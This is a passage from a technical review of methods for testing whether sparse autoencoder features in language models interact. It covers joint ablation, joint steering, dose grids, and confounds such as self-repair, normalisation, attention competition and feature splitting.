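The second case also depends on how a feature is removed. Setting a feature's activation to zero in PolySAE also removes its pair terms. The contrast is then zᵢzⱼ(w·cᵢⱼ) even if the readout is a plain weighted sum w·h, because the decoder is not additive. An experimenter testing these pairs has to state whether the pair term stays when one of its features is removed.

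Koromilas and colleagues also tested whether their features influence GPT-2's output. They added the decoder directions of two related features together and checked whether the word for the combined concept became more likely. PolySAE's directions did better than an ordinary SAE's for 21 of 27 concepts. But the researchers added only dᵢ + dⱼ, without the pair term, and did not test each direction separately. The result shows that the directions are useful, but not that the two features interact.

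Results from a similar architecture suggest that pairs account for little of what an SAE fails to reconstruct. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) trained a second network to predict the reconstruction error of an SAE for OpenLLaMA-3B from the SAE's features. The network reduced the error by about 23%, with 95.5% of the correction coming from linear terms and 4.5% from nonlinear ones. Claflin also found that changing one of the learned combinations affected formal and emotional words non-additively (p = 0.027). That test varied the type of word rather than removing two features separately and together, so it does not measure a pair contrast either.

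### Screening first, then confirming

Every screen misses some interacting pairs, so a good plan uses several screens and checks the pairs they select by joint ablation. Working in stages can save compute, as Zhang and Wang found for single components in GPT-2. They applied the second-order correction only where it was large relative to the gradient estimate, which gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every component with 28% of the compute.

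The first stage of choosing pairs uses one set of inputs. The experimenter counts how often features are active together and discards pairs with too few shared inputs to test. The experimenter then uses each screen to select a fixed number of the remaining pairs. Separate quotas prevent the gradient ranking from excluding backup pairs and let the experimenter compare the screens afterwards.

The second stage tests the nominated pairs by joint ablation on new inputs, so that selection doesn't inflate the estimated contrasts. It also tests a random sample of the pairs that no screen nominated, to estimate how many interacting pairs the screens missed.

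Suppose a million pairs have enough shared inputs, and the screens select 1,000 of them. Joint ablation confirms interactions above a chosen minimum size in 300 of the selected pairs, but in only three of 1,000 random pairs from the rest. The selected pairs are therefore 100 times as likely to interact. But a rate of 0.3% among the other 999,000 pairs implies about 3,000 missed interactions, so the screens found only about 9% of the total, with a wide 95% interval of roughly 3% to 33%. Even if joint ablation had found no interactions among the random pairs, the screens could still have missed up to about 3,000.

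This estimate is meaningful only if the test is strict, because false positives at the usual 5% level would alone add about 50,000 to the count of missed interactions.

Testing all 2,000 pairs with 200 inputs per pair and four runs per input takes 1.6 million runs, or about 350 hours at Kendiukhov's speed. Sharing single-feature runs between pairs would save little, because each pair needs its own inputs. Drawing extra random pairs from features with small gradient estimates would improve the search for hidden backup, as long as the experimenter weights the results to reflect how common such pairs are.

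## Steering several features together

Joint ablation removes what two features contribute to the activation vector on an input, so it works only where both are active. Joint steering adds chosen amounts of their directions to the vector, so it can test the features on any input. It is also the natural way to combine features to change a model's behaviour. But adding too much can disrupt the model, whichever features are steered.

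### Matching the coefficient or the distortion

If d̂_A and d̂_B are decoder directions scaled to length 1, joint steering replaces h with

h + αd̂_A + βd̂_B

The experimenter usually applies the same coefficients α and β at every token. Ablation is equivalent to setting each coefficient, at each token, to the negative of the length of that feature's contribution. Researchers often call a fixed negative coefficient "suppression", but it subtracts the same amount whether the feature is strong, weak or absent, so it can push the model far past the point where the feature is gone.

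Features can also be steered by clamping, which sets a feature's activation to a fixed value. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) avoids clamping because it can amplify a feature where it was weak and suppress it where it was strong. If two features were clamped together, the change in each one's activation would vary from input to input.

Adding two directions also lengthens the push. The sum of two unit directions has length √(2 + 2cos θ), where θ is the angle between them, which is √2 for orthogonal directions. Suppose a model breaks whenever the push is longer than 600. It would still work with a push of 500 along either of two orthogonal directions, but break when both pushes are applied, because their total length is 707. The contrast would then show a strong interaction for any orthogonal pair.

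Joint steering can usefully be compared with single-feature steering in two ways. The first keeps each feature's coefficient the same, so the joint run adds the same vectors as the single runs, as a pair contrast requires. The second gives the single feature a larger coefficient, so that both runs change the length and direction of the activation vector by similar amounts. This tests whether steering both features has a larger effect than an equally large push along one direction.

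Neither comparison guarantees equal steering strength. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) finds that SAE features need different coefficients to produce the same behavioural effect. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports strength as a fraction of the activation vector's typical length, which makes coefficients easier to compare across layers and models. Raj also matches some control directions by how much they change the model's output outside the target behaviour.

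### Suppressing three features in Qwen

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared steering several features at once to steering one at a time in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. In Qwen3-1.7B, they chose three features that are more active when the model answers introspective questions. The features were labeled philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers and wonder, and their directions were nearly orthogonal, with cosines between −0.02 and 0.24.

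Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used three introspective questions and three ordinary tasks: writing a recipe for tomato soup, explaining a car engine and describing how to change a tyre. Suppressing any one feature with a coefficient of −500 left the answers to the ordinary tasks intact. Suppressing all three produced recipes that kept their layout but contained placeholders such as "Level: Beginner (Vc. 100+)", and an engine explanation that repeated the phrase "high-pressure". They concluded that each feature can substitute for the others but the model needs at least some of them. This pattern is backup (superadditive removal).

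They then counted placeholder text under several controls. The norm ratio is the length of the steered activation vector divided by its original length.

| Condition | Coefficient | Length of push | Norm ratio | Outputs with placeholder text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three features | −500 | 956 | 1.50 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
| Philosophy feature alone | −1,000 | 1,000 | 1.57 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| 50 random directions | −1,000 | 1,000 | 1.58 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |
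| Five other triples of features | −500 | 943–964 | – | 0 of 360 |

The first three conditions also turned the activation vector by the same angle (cosine 0.64), so the size of the distortion alone cannot explain the placeholders. Reading the outputs by hand showed that at least three of the six random-direction cases were false alarms, such as "fiscal year (FY)", while none of the seven joint cases were.

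The five other triples are an important control because random directions are a weak control on their own. A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost orthogonal to any given feature, and Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found in *SteerCheck* that such directions cover only a narrow range of possible alternatives. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) gives an example from another Qwen model. A vector for the target task had a normalised effect of 0.54, compared with 0.18 for a random direction and 0.61 to 0.67 for three other structured directions of the same length. The vector would look specific if it were compared only with the random direction.

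### What the suppression result supports

The 72 outputs came from only six prompts, so they are weaker evidence than 72 independent outputs would be. Four of the seven cases came from the recipe prompt, two from the tyre prompt and one from an introspective question. Resampling the prompts, instead of treating every output as independent, widens the 95% interval from 5–19% to roughly 1–21%, which is still above the rate for random directions. On the recipe prompt alone, there were 4 cases in 12 outputs with joint suppression and 2 in 400 with random directions.

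Testing whether these three features are special requires comparing directions or triples rather than individual outputs. No random direction produced more than two cases in its 48 outputs, so the joint condition ranks first among 51 (p = 0.02). Ranking first against five other triples gives only p = 1/6, however many outputs each produces.

The placeholder detector also favours the original triple. One of its two rules matches "Vc." followed by a number, as in the soup recipe, and the other matches codes in capital letters, so a triple that filled gaps in another way could score zero. The other triples also damaged the text. A simple repetition detector flagged between 8% and 54% of their outputs, compared with 4% for the original triple. The result therefore supports the claim that the original triple causes a different kind of damage, but not that it causes more damage.

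The experiment also doesn't show that writing a recipe normally requires these features. The philosophy feature's average activation was only 11.9 higher in introspective answers that used the model's typical philosophical vocabulary than in ordinary tasks. If the feature's decoder direction has length 1, steering with a coefficient of −500 subtracts about 42 times that difference, even when the feature is barely active in the recipe. Zero ablation of all three features on the recipe prompt would test much more directly whether the model needs them to write it.

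Two features with nearly orthogonal directions can still interact, because later layers can combine them or use either one for the same purpose. Reducing overlap did make one intervention more reliable. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) trained SAEs with a penalty on overlapping directions and adapted Gemma 2 2B to them. When they replaced the feature for one first name with the feature for another, the new name appeared in 75% of answers with the strongest penalty and 62% with no penalty.

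### What the pairs alone showed

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also suppressed each of the three pairs at −500. Most outputs for the recipe and tyre prompts stayed readable, but suppressing any pair broke the engine explanation. Suppressing all three features broke all three ordinary tasks.

On the recipe and tyre prompts, the damage therefore seems to depend mainly on the third feature. The engine prompt may just be more fragile. Each feature alone broke it at −1,000, and the combined push from each pair had a length of about 700 to 790, so a threshold between 500 and 700 would explain the results without any special relation between the features.

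Measuring the three-way interaction takes eight conditions: no steering, each feature alone, each pair and all three. Comparing joint steering with steering one feature uses only two of them. The study describes the pairs' outputs in words and gives no rates, so readers can't calculate the interaction from the published results. An estimate would also be noisy. If the noise in each condition is independent, the estimate's eight terms give it twice the variance of an estimate of a two-way interaction.

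### Amplification and other models

The choice of matching had a large effect when the researchers amplified the features. With a coefficient of +500 on all three, 32 of 36 outputs for the ordinary tasks contained philosophical words such as "consciousness". Amplifying the philosophy feature alone at +500 produced such words in none of 45 outputs, but at +1,000, where the distortion matched that of the joint steering, it produced them in 25 of 45.

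The table compares steering each set of features jointly to steering one feature from that set. For Gemma and Llama, the measure is the share of ordinary outputs that the repetition detector flagged.

| Test | Joint | One feature, same coefficient | One feature, similar distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, amplified: philosophical words | 88.9% | 0% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, amplified: broken output | 58.3% | 0% | 38.9% |
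| Llama-3.1-8B, suppressed: broken output | 20.8% | 0% | 12.5% |

In every row, steering a single feature has no effect at the coefficient used for joint steering, but it has more than half of the joint effect when the push is about as long as the joint one. Much of the apparent gain from combining features therefore comes from pushing harder. The Gemma value in the last column is for the nearest available coefficient, whose push was 16% longer than the joint one. Pushes of the same length as the joint one but in random directions broke only 1.7% of Gemma's ordinary outputs, so the feature directions matter in Gemma too.

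In Llama, joint and single suppression reduced vocabulary by about the same amount at similar distortion, and their intervals overlap heavily. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen accept that joint suppression mainly adds magnitude in this case. When they amplified Llama's features instead, steering several together reduced vocabulary much more than steering one did at matched distortion.

Another weakness of the Qwen comparison is that it compares joint steering only with steering the philosophy feature alone. In a separate test, the researchers amplified the disclaimer feature alone at +500 on the same six prompts and asked two AI labellers to describe the outputs. Both described philosophical contemplation "applied indiscriminately to any topic". The disclaimer feature alone may account for much of the 88.9%, so the comparison with 0% cannot show that the features interact.

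### Damage that the detectors missed

The repetition detector flags an output if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats a word six times in a row or contains 21 identical characters in a row. It flagged none of the ordinary outputs when Qwen's three features were amplified at +500. But the lexical diversity of these outputs, the share of words that are distinct, was only 35% of the unsteered level, and every output failed a stricter check for repeated phrases or low diversity. An experimenter using the repetition detector as the readout would have missed this damage and used zero as the joint value when calculating the contrast.

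The engine explanations in the suppression test show the same problem. The repetition and placeholder detectors both scored them zero, even though the explanations repeat "high-pressure".

Diversity scores can also miss damage. With joint suppression at −1,000, diversity was 95% of the unsteered level, although the repetition detector flagged 31% of outputs. Measuring how poorly the unsteered model predicts the text is no more reliable, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. One feature's output was nonsense but scored only 1.3 times as high as normal text on this measure. A joint steering test therefore needs several measures of quality as well as the target readout.

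### Running a dose grid

In a dose grid, the experimenter steers two features at several strengths to see whether they interact throughout the range or only at extreme strengths. Ma and colleagues used fixed coefficients when they tested steering combinations on MMLU-Pro, so their results cannot show this.

1. Steer each feature alone, in both directions, to find the range where it affects the readout and the text remains coherent.
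2. Choose about five levels for each feature, including zero. Spacing them by the size of the single effects, instead of by the coefficients, makes the doses easier to compare.
3. Run every combination on the same prompts.
4. Calculate the contrast for each combination in which both coefficients are nonzero:

I(α, β) = y(α, β) − y(α, 0) − y(0, β) + y(0, 0)

Here y(α, β) is the readout with steering coefficients α and β. A positive contrast means steering both features raises the readout by more than the sum of the two separate changes. Five levels per feature give 25 conditions and 16 contrasts. With 200 prompts, that takes 5,000 forward passes if the readout is a logit difference at one position, but far more computation if the model writes long answers.

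The readout's scale matters even more here than in ablation. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives a linear effect of steering strength on a concept's log-odds, assuming that a linear direction represents the concept. Suppose two features both act this way, and the log-odds are −4 + 2a + 2b, where a and b are the doses. Every contrast is zero in log-odds, but the contrasts in probability are:

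| Dose of A | B = 1 | B = 2 | B = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.28 | +0.28 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.28 | 0 | −0.37 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.37 | −0.74 |

An experimenter who tested only one steering strength could report cooperation, independence or interference, depending on the strength they chose. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that in a simplified model, the probability of most next words rises to a peak and then falls as steering gets stronger, and they found the same pattern in tests on real language models. Two features could therefore seem to interfere simply because steering both goes past the peak.

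The edges of the grid provide a check for this kind of curvature. Doubling the dose of A amounts to combining A with itself, which gives the self-contrast

y(2α, 0) − 2y(α, 0) + y(0, 0)

If the contrast of A and B is no larger than their self-contrasts, a nonlinear response to stronger steering could explain it. In Qwen, steering the philosophy feature alone produced philosophical words in 0% of ordinary outputs at +500 and 55.6% at +1,000, so its self-contrast was about +56 percentage points.

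A contrast that grows in proportion to αβ across the grid indicates that the features already interact at small doses. A contrast that stays near zero until both doses are large suggests a threshold or general breakdown, especially if text quality falls at the same point. Repeating the grid with B replaced by control features of similar effect shows whether the interaction is specific to A and B.

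### Changing a country and a relation together

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) steered whole groups of features. They linked features in adjacent layers of Gemma 2 2B whose activations rose and fell together across a prompt, then dropped features active on more than 1% of ordinary text. The remaining connected groups included some for countries and others for relations such as "capital" or "language".

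To change the model's answer, the intervention ablated the feature groups for the country and relation in the prompt and amplified the groups for a new country and relation. For a question about China's currency, switching the country to Nigeria and the relation to "language" made the model answer "English" with 96% probability. The table gives average success rates, and its last column is the product of the rates for switching the country alone and the relation alone.

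| Task | Change concept (country or word) | Change relation | Change both | Product of single rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% | 89% |
| Country facts, one feature per group | 83% | 83% | 75% | 69% |
| Country facts, Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 97% | 92% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% | 74% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% | 11% |

For country facts, changing both at once succeeded about as often as it would if the two changes failed independently. It succeeded less often than that for translation and more often for verbs, but the verb averages combine very different relations, from finding a synonym to giving the first letter.

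Combining two steering vectors can weaken the effect of each. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) steered models towards two traits at once and found that expression of the traits fell by at least 15% with every method tested, and that one trait often dominated.

Edits can compose successfully even when their effects are not additive. In the China example, changing only the country should give "naira", and changing only the relation should give "Chinese". The probability of "English" would then be high only when both change, which is the AND pattern, with a contrast near +1.

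The logits could still be additive. Suppose the Nigeria group adds 4 to the logits of "Abuja", "naira" and "English", and the language group adds 4 to those of "Chinese", "French" and "English". "English" gains 8 and can overtake all the others. The same answer would appear if neither group changed the logit of "English" on its own but the two together added 8. The contrast for that logit is 0 in the first case and +8 in the second, so telling them apart requires recording the logit of "English" with neither group changed, with each changed alone and with both changed.

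## Finding out why an effect is not additive

A nonzero contrast shows that the effects of two features do not add, but it does not show that the model computes anything from the two together. The same result can also come from other mechanisms in the later layers, from the size of the intervention, or from how the SAE divided the activation vector.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove a formula for how a component's effect depends on the rest of the input. The same calculus applies to the contributions u and v of two features in one layer:

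I = uᵀH̄v

H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the readout, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the four tested activation vectors. The averaging makes the formula exact for any smooth network, whereas second derivatives at a single point give only an estimate. A contrast can be large because the contributions are large or because the later layers curve strongly between the four vectors. The causes of non-additivity that lie in the model differ in where that curvature comes from.

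### A later component that needs both features

In a true conjunction, a later component reads both features and produces its full output only when both are present. The contrast is positive if that output supports the readout. Neurons in many current models can compute a conjunction by multiplication. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through an activation function and multiplies the result by the other sum. If A supplies one factor and B the other, neither has an effect without the other.

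At the SAE's own layer, the contrast of the activation vector is zero by construction. The interaction begins at the first component whose input is additive and whose output is not. An experimenter who stored the later activations in all four runs can search for this component without running the model again, because the contrast formula can be applied to the activation of any neuron or attention head instead of the readout.

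To test whether this component matters, the experimenter then patches it by repeating the four runs with its output held at its value from the run with both features kept. If the contrast falls to nearly zero, the interaction reaches the readout through this component. A component that only passes on an earlier interaction would give the same result, so the experimenter has to find where the interaction starts before patching.

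### Backup and self-repair

Removing part of a language model often does less damage than the part's own contribution would suggest, an effect called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model while it recalled facts. A later attention layer then contributed more to the answer, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the answer's logit, lowered it less. At middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair of single attention heads on ordinary text, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token.

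The two changes that McGrath and colleagues observed can give the same contrast. Suppose an early component P adds 1 to the readout, and a later component N makes up for 70% of the loss when P is removed.

| What N does | Both kept | Only P kept | Only N kept | Neither kept | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup: adds 0.7 only when P is missing | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Erasure: subtracts 0.7 only when P is present | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.7 |

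The single removals tell them apart. Removing N alone changes nothing if N is a backup, but raises the readout if N erases.

Removing a feature cannot change another feature in the same layer, but a later component may compensate for the removal of both. This compensation makes the features' effects non-additive only if it has a limit or a threshold. Suppose A and B each add 1 to the output, and a later component restores 70% of whatever is missing. Removing one feature lowers the output by 0.3 and removing both lowers it by 0.6, so the effects add. If the component can restore at most 0.7 in total, removing one feature still lowers the output by 0.3, but removing both lowers it by 1.3, and the contrast is −0.7.

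Ahmad and colleagues tested whether compensation is proportional. They asked models to judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons per model that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then moved these neurons' activations in steps from the value on one statement to the value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and then past it. Of 81 downstream directions, 68 responded with a reliable slope. Of these, 52 were "counterweights", which oppose the main neurons' signal, but less as it weakens. Straight lines fitted to three steps predicted the responses at the steps in between with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. Beyond the matching statement's value, the responses levelled off.

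On this account, most self-repair comes from a coupling that already operates in the intact model, rather than one that switches on after an ablation. The evidence covers one task with a one-word answer, plus seven attention heads in GPT-2's recipient-naming task, so dormant backups, which act only after a failure, may still exist elsewhere. Removing A in small steps can distinguish a counterweight, whose effect changes from the first step, from a dormant backup, whose effect changes only after a threshold.

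An experimenter can confirm that a suspected backup is responsible for the repair by preventing it from responding. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) did this in the recipient-naming task. Removing GPT-2's three main heads lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. The researchers then removed only the main heads and held the backups at their outputs from the intact model, which kept the backups' ordinary contributions but blocked any increase. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. For a pair of features, an experimenter would remove both and hold the suspected component at its output from the intact model.

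### Floors and ceilings

A readout at its floor gives a positive contrast, as a conjunction does, and a readout at its ceiling gives a negative one, as backup does. The quickest check is to change the readout, which needs no new runs if the experimenter saved the logits. If the contrast disappears when the readout is changed from probabilities to logits, it came from the scale of the readout.

Saturation inside the model survives a change of readout. Halving both removals shows where in the range the curvature lies:

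- If the curvature is constant, as it is for the product of two activations, a quarter of the contrast remains.
- If the readout bends only near full removal, much less than a quarter remains. For the DNABERT-2 pair, it was about a thirty-eighth.
- If the bend is close to the intact state, more than a quarter remains. For ReLU(a + b − 1.75), the contrast is 0.25 under both full and half removal, because even half of one feature is enough to take the readout to its floor.

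Vaidyanathan and colleagues found roughly constant curvature for six heads in GPT-2. As they moved each head's activation towards its replacement value, the head's interaction with the rest of the input grew about linearly. The sign depended on the head's role, and was negative for a head that copies the name into the answer but positive for one that helps suppress the wrong name.

A floor could also account for part of the subadditivity in Geneformer. Kendiukhov classed 94.1% of the triplet results as subadditive, and the one triplet that mixed two pathways had a ratio of 0.56, close to the 0.59 for the others. If the subadditivity came from gates within each pathway, the mixed triplet should have been closer to additive. One triplet is weak evidence, but such uniform results suggest a cause common to all the features, such as the floor on later activations or the standardisation of the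 effects.

### Rescaling by normalisation

Removing a contribution usually shortens the activation vector, and normalisation then enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda express the change in a logit as

ΔL = (S/S′ − 1)L + (S/S′)Δ

where L is the original logit, Δ is the change in the removed part's own contribution, and S and S′ are the normalisation factors before and after removal. The first term usually offsets part of the loss.

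Normalisation can hide much of a single feature's effect while hardly changing the contrast. Suppose the logit is 10, and that A and B each add 0.5 to it and each supply 4% of the vector's squared length, at right angles to everything else. Removing one lowers the logit to 9.696 instead of 9.5, so normalisation hides about 40% of the effect. Removing both lowers it to 9.383, and the contrast is only −0.009. If each feature supplied 40% of the squared length, the logit would rise to 12.26 after one removal and 20.12 after both, for a contrast of +5.60. Normalisation is therefore a likely cause of non-additivity mainly when the features make up a large part of the vector, and the resulting contrast can have either sign.

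One can test whether normalisation contributes to an interaction by repeating the four runs with every normalisation factor fixed at its value in the intact model. When Gong and colleagues did this, removing a known backup head still had a larger effect once the main heads were gone. The increase was about 80% as large as when the factors could vary, so normalisation explained only a small part of that interaction.

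Other estimates vary widely. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation repairs roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, while Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to it. The estimates probably differ because the studies used different interventions. For one head in Pythia-160M, zero ablation reduced the normalisation factor on every token where the head mattered most, and resampling reduced it on 91% of them. Ahmad and colleagues exchanged a neuron's values between two similar statements, which need not shorten the vector being normalised. Removing an SAE feature is closer to zero ablation, so the larger estimate is safer to use.

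### Competition in attention

Attention weights always sum to 1, so lowering one raises the others. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three positions. The first two each have a weight of 0.5 and hold the value 1, and the third has a weight of 0 and holds the value 0. Removing the attention score of either of the first two moves all the weight to the other, so the output stays at 1. Removing both scores moves the weight to the third position, so the output drops to 0.

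If feature A raises the first score and feature B raises the second, their contrast is −1. This looks like backup, although no later component has changed its behaviour to compensate. Gradient-based screens also tend to miss such pairs, because when one score increases, the gain from its position equals the loss from the other position, and the two gradients cancel.

To test for competition, the experimenter repeats the four runs with the attention weights fixed at their intact values. If the contrast disappears, it came from changes in those weights. A negative contrast between features at different positions suggests competition, especially if removing A moves attention to B's position. A positive contrast suggests that one feature sets an attention weight and the other supplies the content that weight multiplies.

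### Activations outside the normal range

Rushing and Nanda warn that an ablation can produce activations that no input would, and that models may respond to them erratically. These erratic responses don't typically push the interaction contrast in one particular direction. But a general breakdown of the model is most likely in the joint run, so a breakdown often looks like a superadditive effect.

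Setting even a single activation to zero can be an extreme change. Ahmad and colleagues measure interventions on a scale where +1 is a neuron's value on the current statement and −1 is its value on the opposite one. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3.5 on a true statement and 2.5 on the matching false one. Setting it to 0 corresponds to −6 on the true statement, far past the opposite value, and +6 on the false statement, which strengthens the original signal. Zero is a more ordinary value for most SAE features, but not for those that are almost always active.

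Replacing the activations with values from other inputs or removing less reduces the problem. Controls that do similar damage show whether the result is specific. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched GPT-2's main heads in damage, change in output and depth. They then ranked the other heads by how much their ablation effects grew after each set was removed. With the main heads removed, a known backup ranked above a random other head about 94% of the time. With the matched sets removed, this fell to 40%, which is worse than chance. If general disruption explained the growth, the two results would have been similar.

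### One concept divided between features

The two features in a pair may also be parts of one concept. In feature splitting, an SAE uses several features for a concept that a smaller SAE might represent with one. Chanin and colleagues found separate features for words starting with lowercase and uppercase L. Suppose two such features are active in one prompt, each adds one unit of "starts with L", and the response of the later layers is min(1, total). Their contrast is then −1, as it is for backup. An SAE with a single feature for the letter would contain no such pair. The contrast is real, but it describes how the model responds to different amounts of one concept.

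Chanin and colleagues detect splits by training a classifier for the concept on a few features at a time. For L, adding a second feature improved the classifier sharply, which indicates a split, but for N it did not.

In absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one's role. In one SAE, the "starts with S" feature is inactive on the word "short", and a feature for that word is active instead. The "short" feature points about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main feature does, but it is about five times as active, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. Ablating it strongly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" direction from its contribution before ablating the rest, the ablation had no significant effect.

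An experimenter testing "starts with S" against a feature for the spelling task would therefore get a contrast of zero on "short", because the "starts with S" feature is inactive there. The interaction would instead appear between the spelling feature and the "short" feature, which would wrongly suggest that the meaning of "short" matters. Repeating the test with the "starts with S" direction removed from the "short" feature's contribution would correct this.

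### Massive activations

Massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector, cause another problem in the dictionary. They can make a single direction account for up to 99.9% of the variance in a layer. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs often rebuild this direction from several features whose components in other directions cancel out.

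Suppose two features each point 80° away from the dominant direction, on opposite sides, and together reconstruct a signal of length 1 along it. Removing either one leaves a squared error of about 8.3, because nothing then cancels the other's sideways part. Removing both leaves a squared error of 1, so the effect of removal is subadditive, but only because of how the SAE divided one signal.

The study tested this by splitting the contributions of the 50 most important features in each of nine models into a part along the dominant direction and a part orthogonal to it. Removing only the orthogonal part reproduced between 71% and 107% of the summed single-feature effects, and at least 87% in seven models. Most of the damage from these single ablations therefore did not come from losing the dominant signal, which fits the idea that the ablations break a cancellation.

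The results for Qwen-2.5-7B show how misleading a joint ablation can then be. The numbers are increases in loss.

| Part removed | Sum of 50 single removals | Joint removal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole contribution | 5.50 | 5.65 | 1.03 |
| Part along the dominant direction | 0.28 | 4.43 | 16 |
| Orthogonal part | 5.07 | 1.98 | 0.39 |

The effects of removing the features' whole contributions seem almost perfectly additive, but the effects of removing only the parts along the dominant direction are strongly superadditive, and those of removing only the parts outside it are strongly subadditive. An experimenter who removed only the whole contributions (the first row) would conclude that the features do not interact.

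The joint ablation of whole contributions is also the run that overflowed in float16, a 16-bit format that cannot hold numbers above 65,504. Its replacement, bfloat16, has a much larger range but rounds more coarsely. Between 16 and 32, it can represent only multiples of 0.125, so a contrast of 0.1 between logits of that size could be a rounding error. Overflow and rounding can both affect the joint run more than the others and so look like interactions. Repeating a surprising result in 32-bit arithmetic rules them out.

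### Repeating the test with another SAE

If an interaction belongs to the model, it should reappear with an SAE trained from another random seed or with a different number of features. Feature indices differ between SAEs, so the experimenter must first match features between them. One method is to compare decoder directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* counts two features as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. Comparing directions alone can mislead, so it helps to check that the matched features are active on the same kinds of text and that removing each has similar effects on the same prompts.

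Important features can be the hardest to match across SAEs. In the five most affected models, on average only 4% to 13% of the 50 most important features had a match in a second SAE. Excluding features with a squared cosine of at least 0.01 to the dominant direction raised this to between 77.5% and 96% of the top 50. The exclusion removed less than 4% of the active dictionary, so it is a sensible step before choosing pairs.

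A single feature in one SAE may correspond to several in a wider SAE. The experimenter then has to remove the whole group together, or the contrast will compare parts of a concept with a whole one. Ma and colleagues' rotations showed that dividing the same vector differently changes how additive the effects are, so it is normal for the size of the contrast to vary somewhat between SAEs. If the contrast changes sign, or disappears even though both features have good matches, it is more likely to be a property of the dictionary.

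### Choosing the next test

The table lists possible observations, the likely cause of each and the most useful test. Several causes can act at once, so if a test removes half of the contrast, other causes may account for the rest.

| Observation | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the readout from probabilities to logits removes the contrast | Scale of the readout | Repeat on prompts with different baselines |
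| Halving both removals leaves about a quarter of the contrast | Smooth interaction, such as a product | Find the first later component with a contrast of its own |
| Halving leaves far less than a quarter | Threshold, backup with a limit, or general breakdown | Use resampled values and several removal strengths |
| Halving leaves more than a quarter | Floor or ceiling near the intact state | Compare the four readouts with the limits of the scale |
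| B is in a later layer, and its activation changes when A is removed | Chain from A to B, backup or erasure | Hold B at its original value and recompute the contrast |
| Removing B alone raises the readout, but not once A is gone | Erasure by B | Remove A in small steps and track B's effect |
| Patching the later component that reads both features to its intact output removes the contrast | Conjunction or backup in that component | Check whether its input is additive, then use the four readouts to tell an AND from an OR |
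| Fixing the normalisation factors removes the contrast | Rescaling | Test control pairs that supply as much of the vector's length |
| Fixing the attention weights removes the contrast | Competition, or a weight multiplied by content | Record where attention moves after each removal |
| Removing either feature does damage, and removing both does less | Cancelling contributions | Remove the parts along and orthogonal to the dominant direction separately |
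| The contrast does not recur in another SAE | Splitting, absorption or a poor match | Remove the matching group of features, or the concept's direction |
| The contrast changes with the number format | Overflow or rounding | Repeat all four runs in 32-bit arithmetic |
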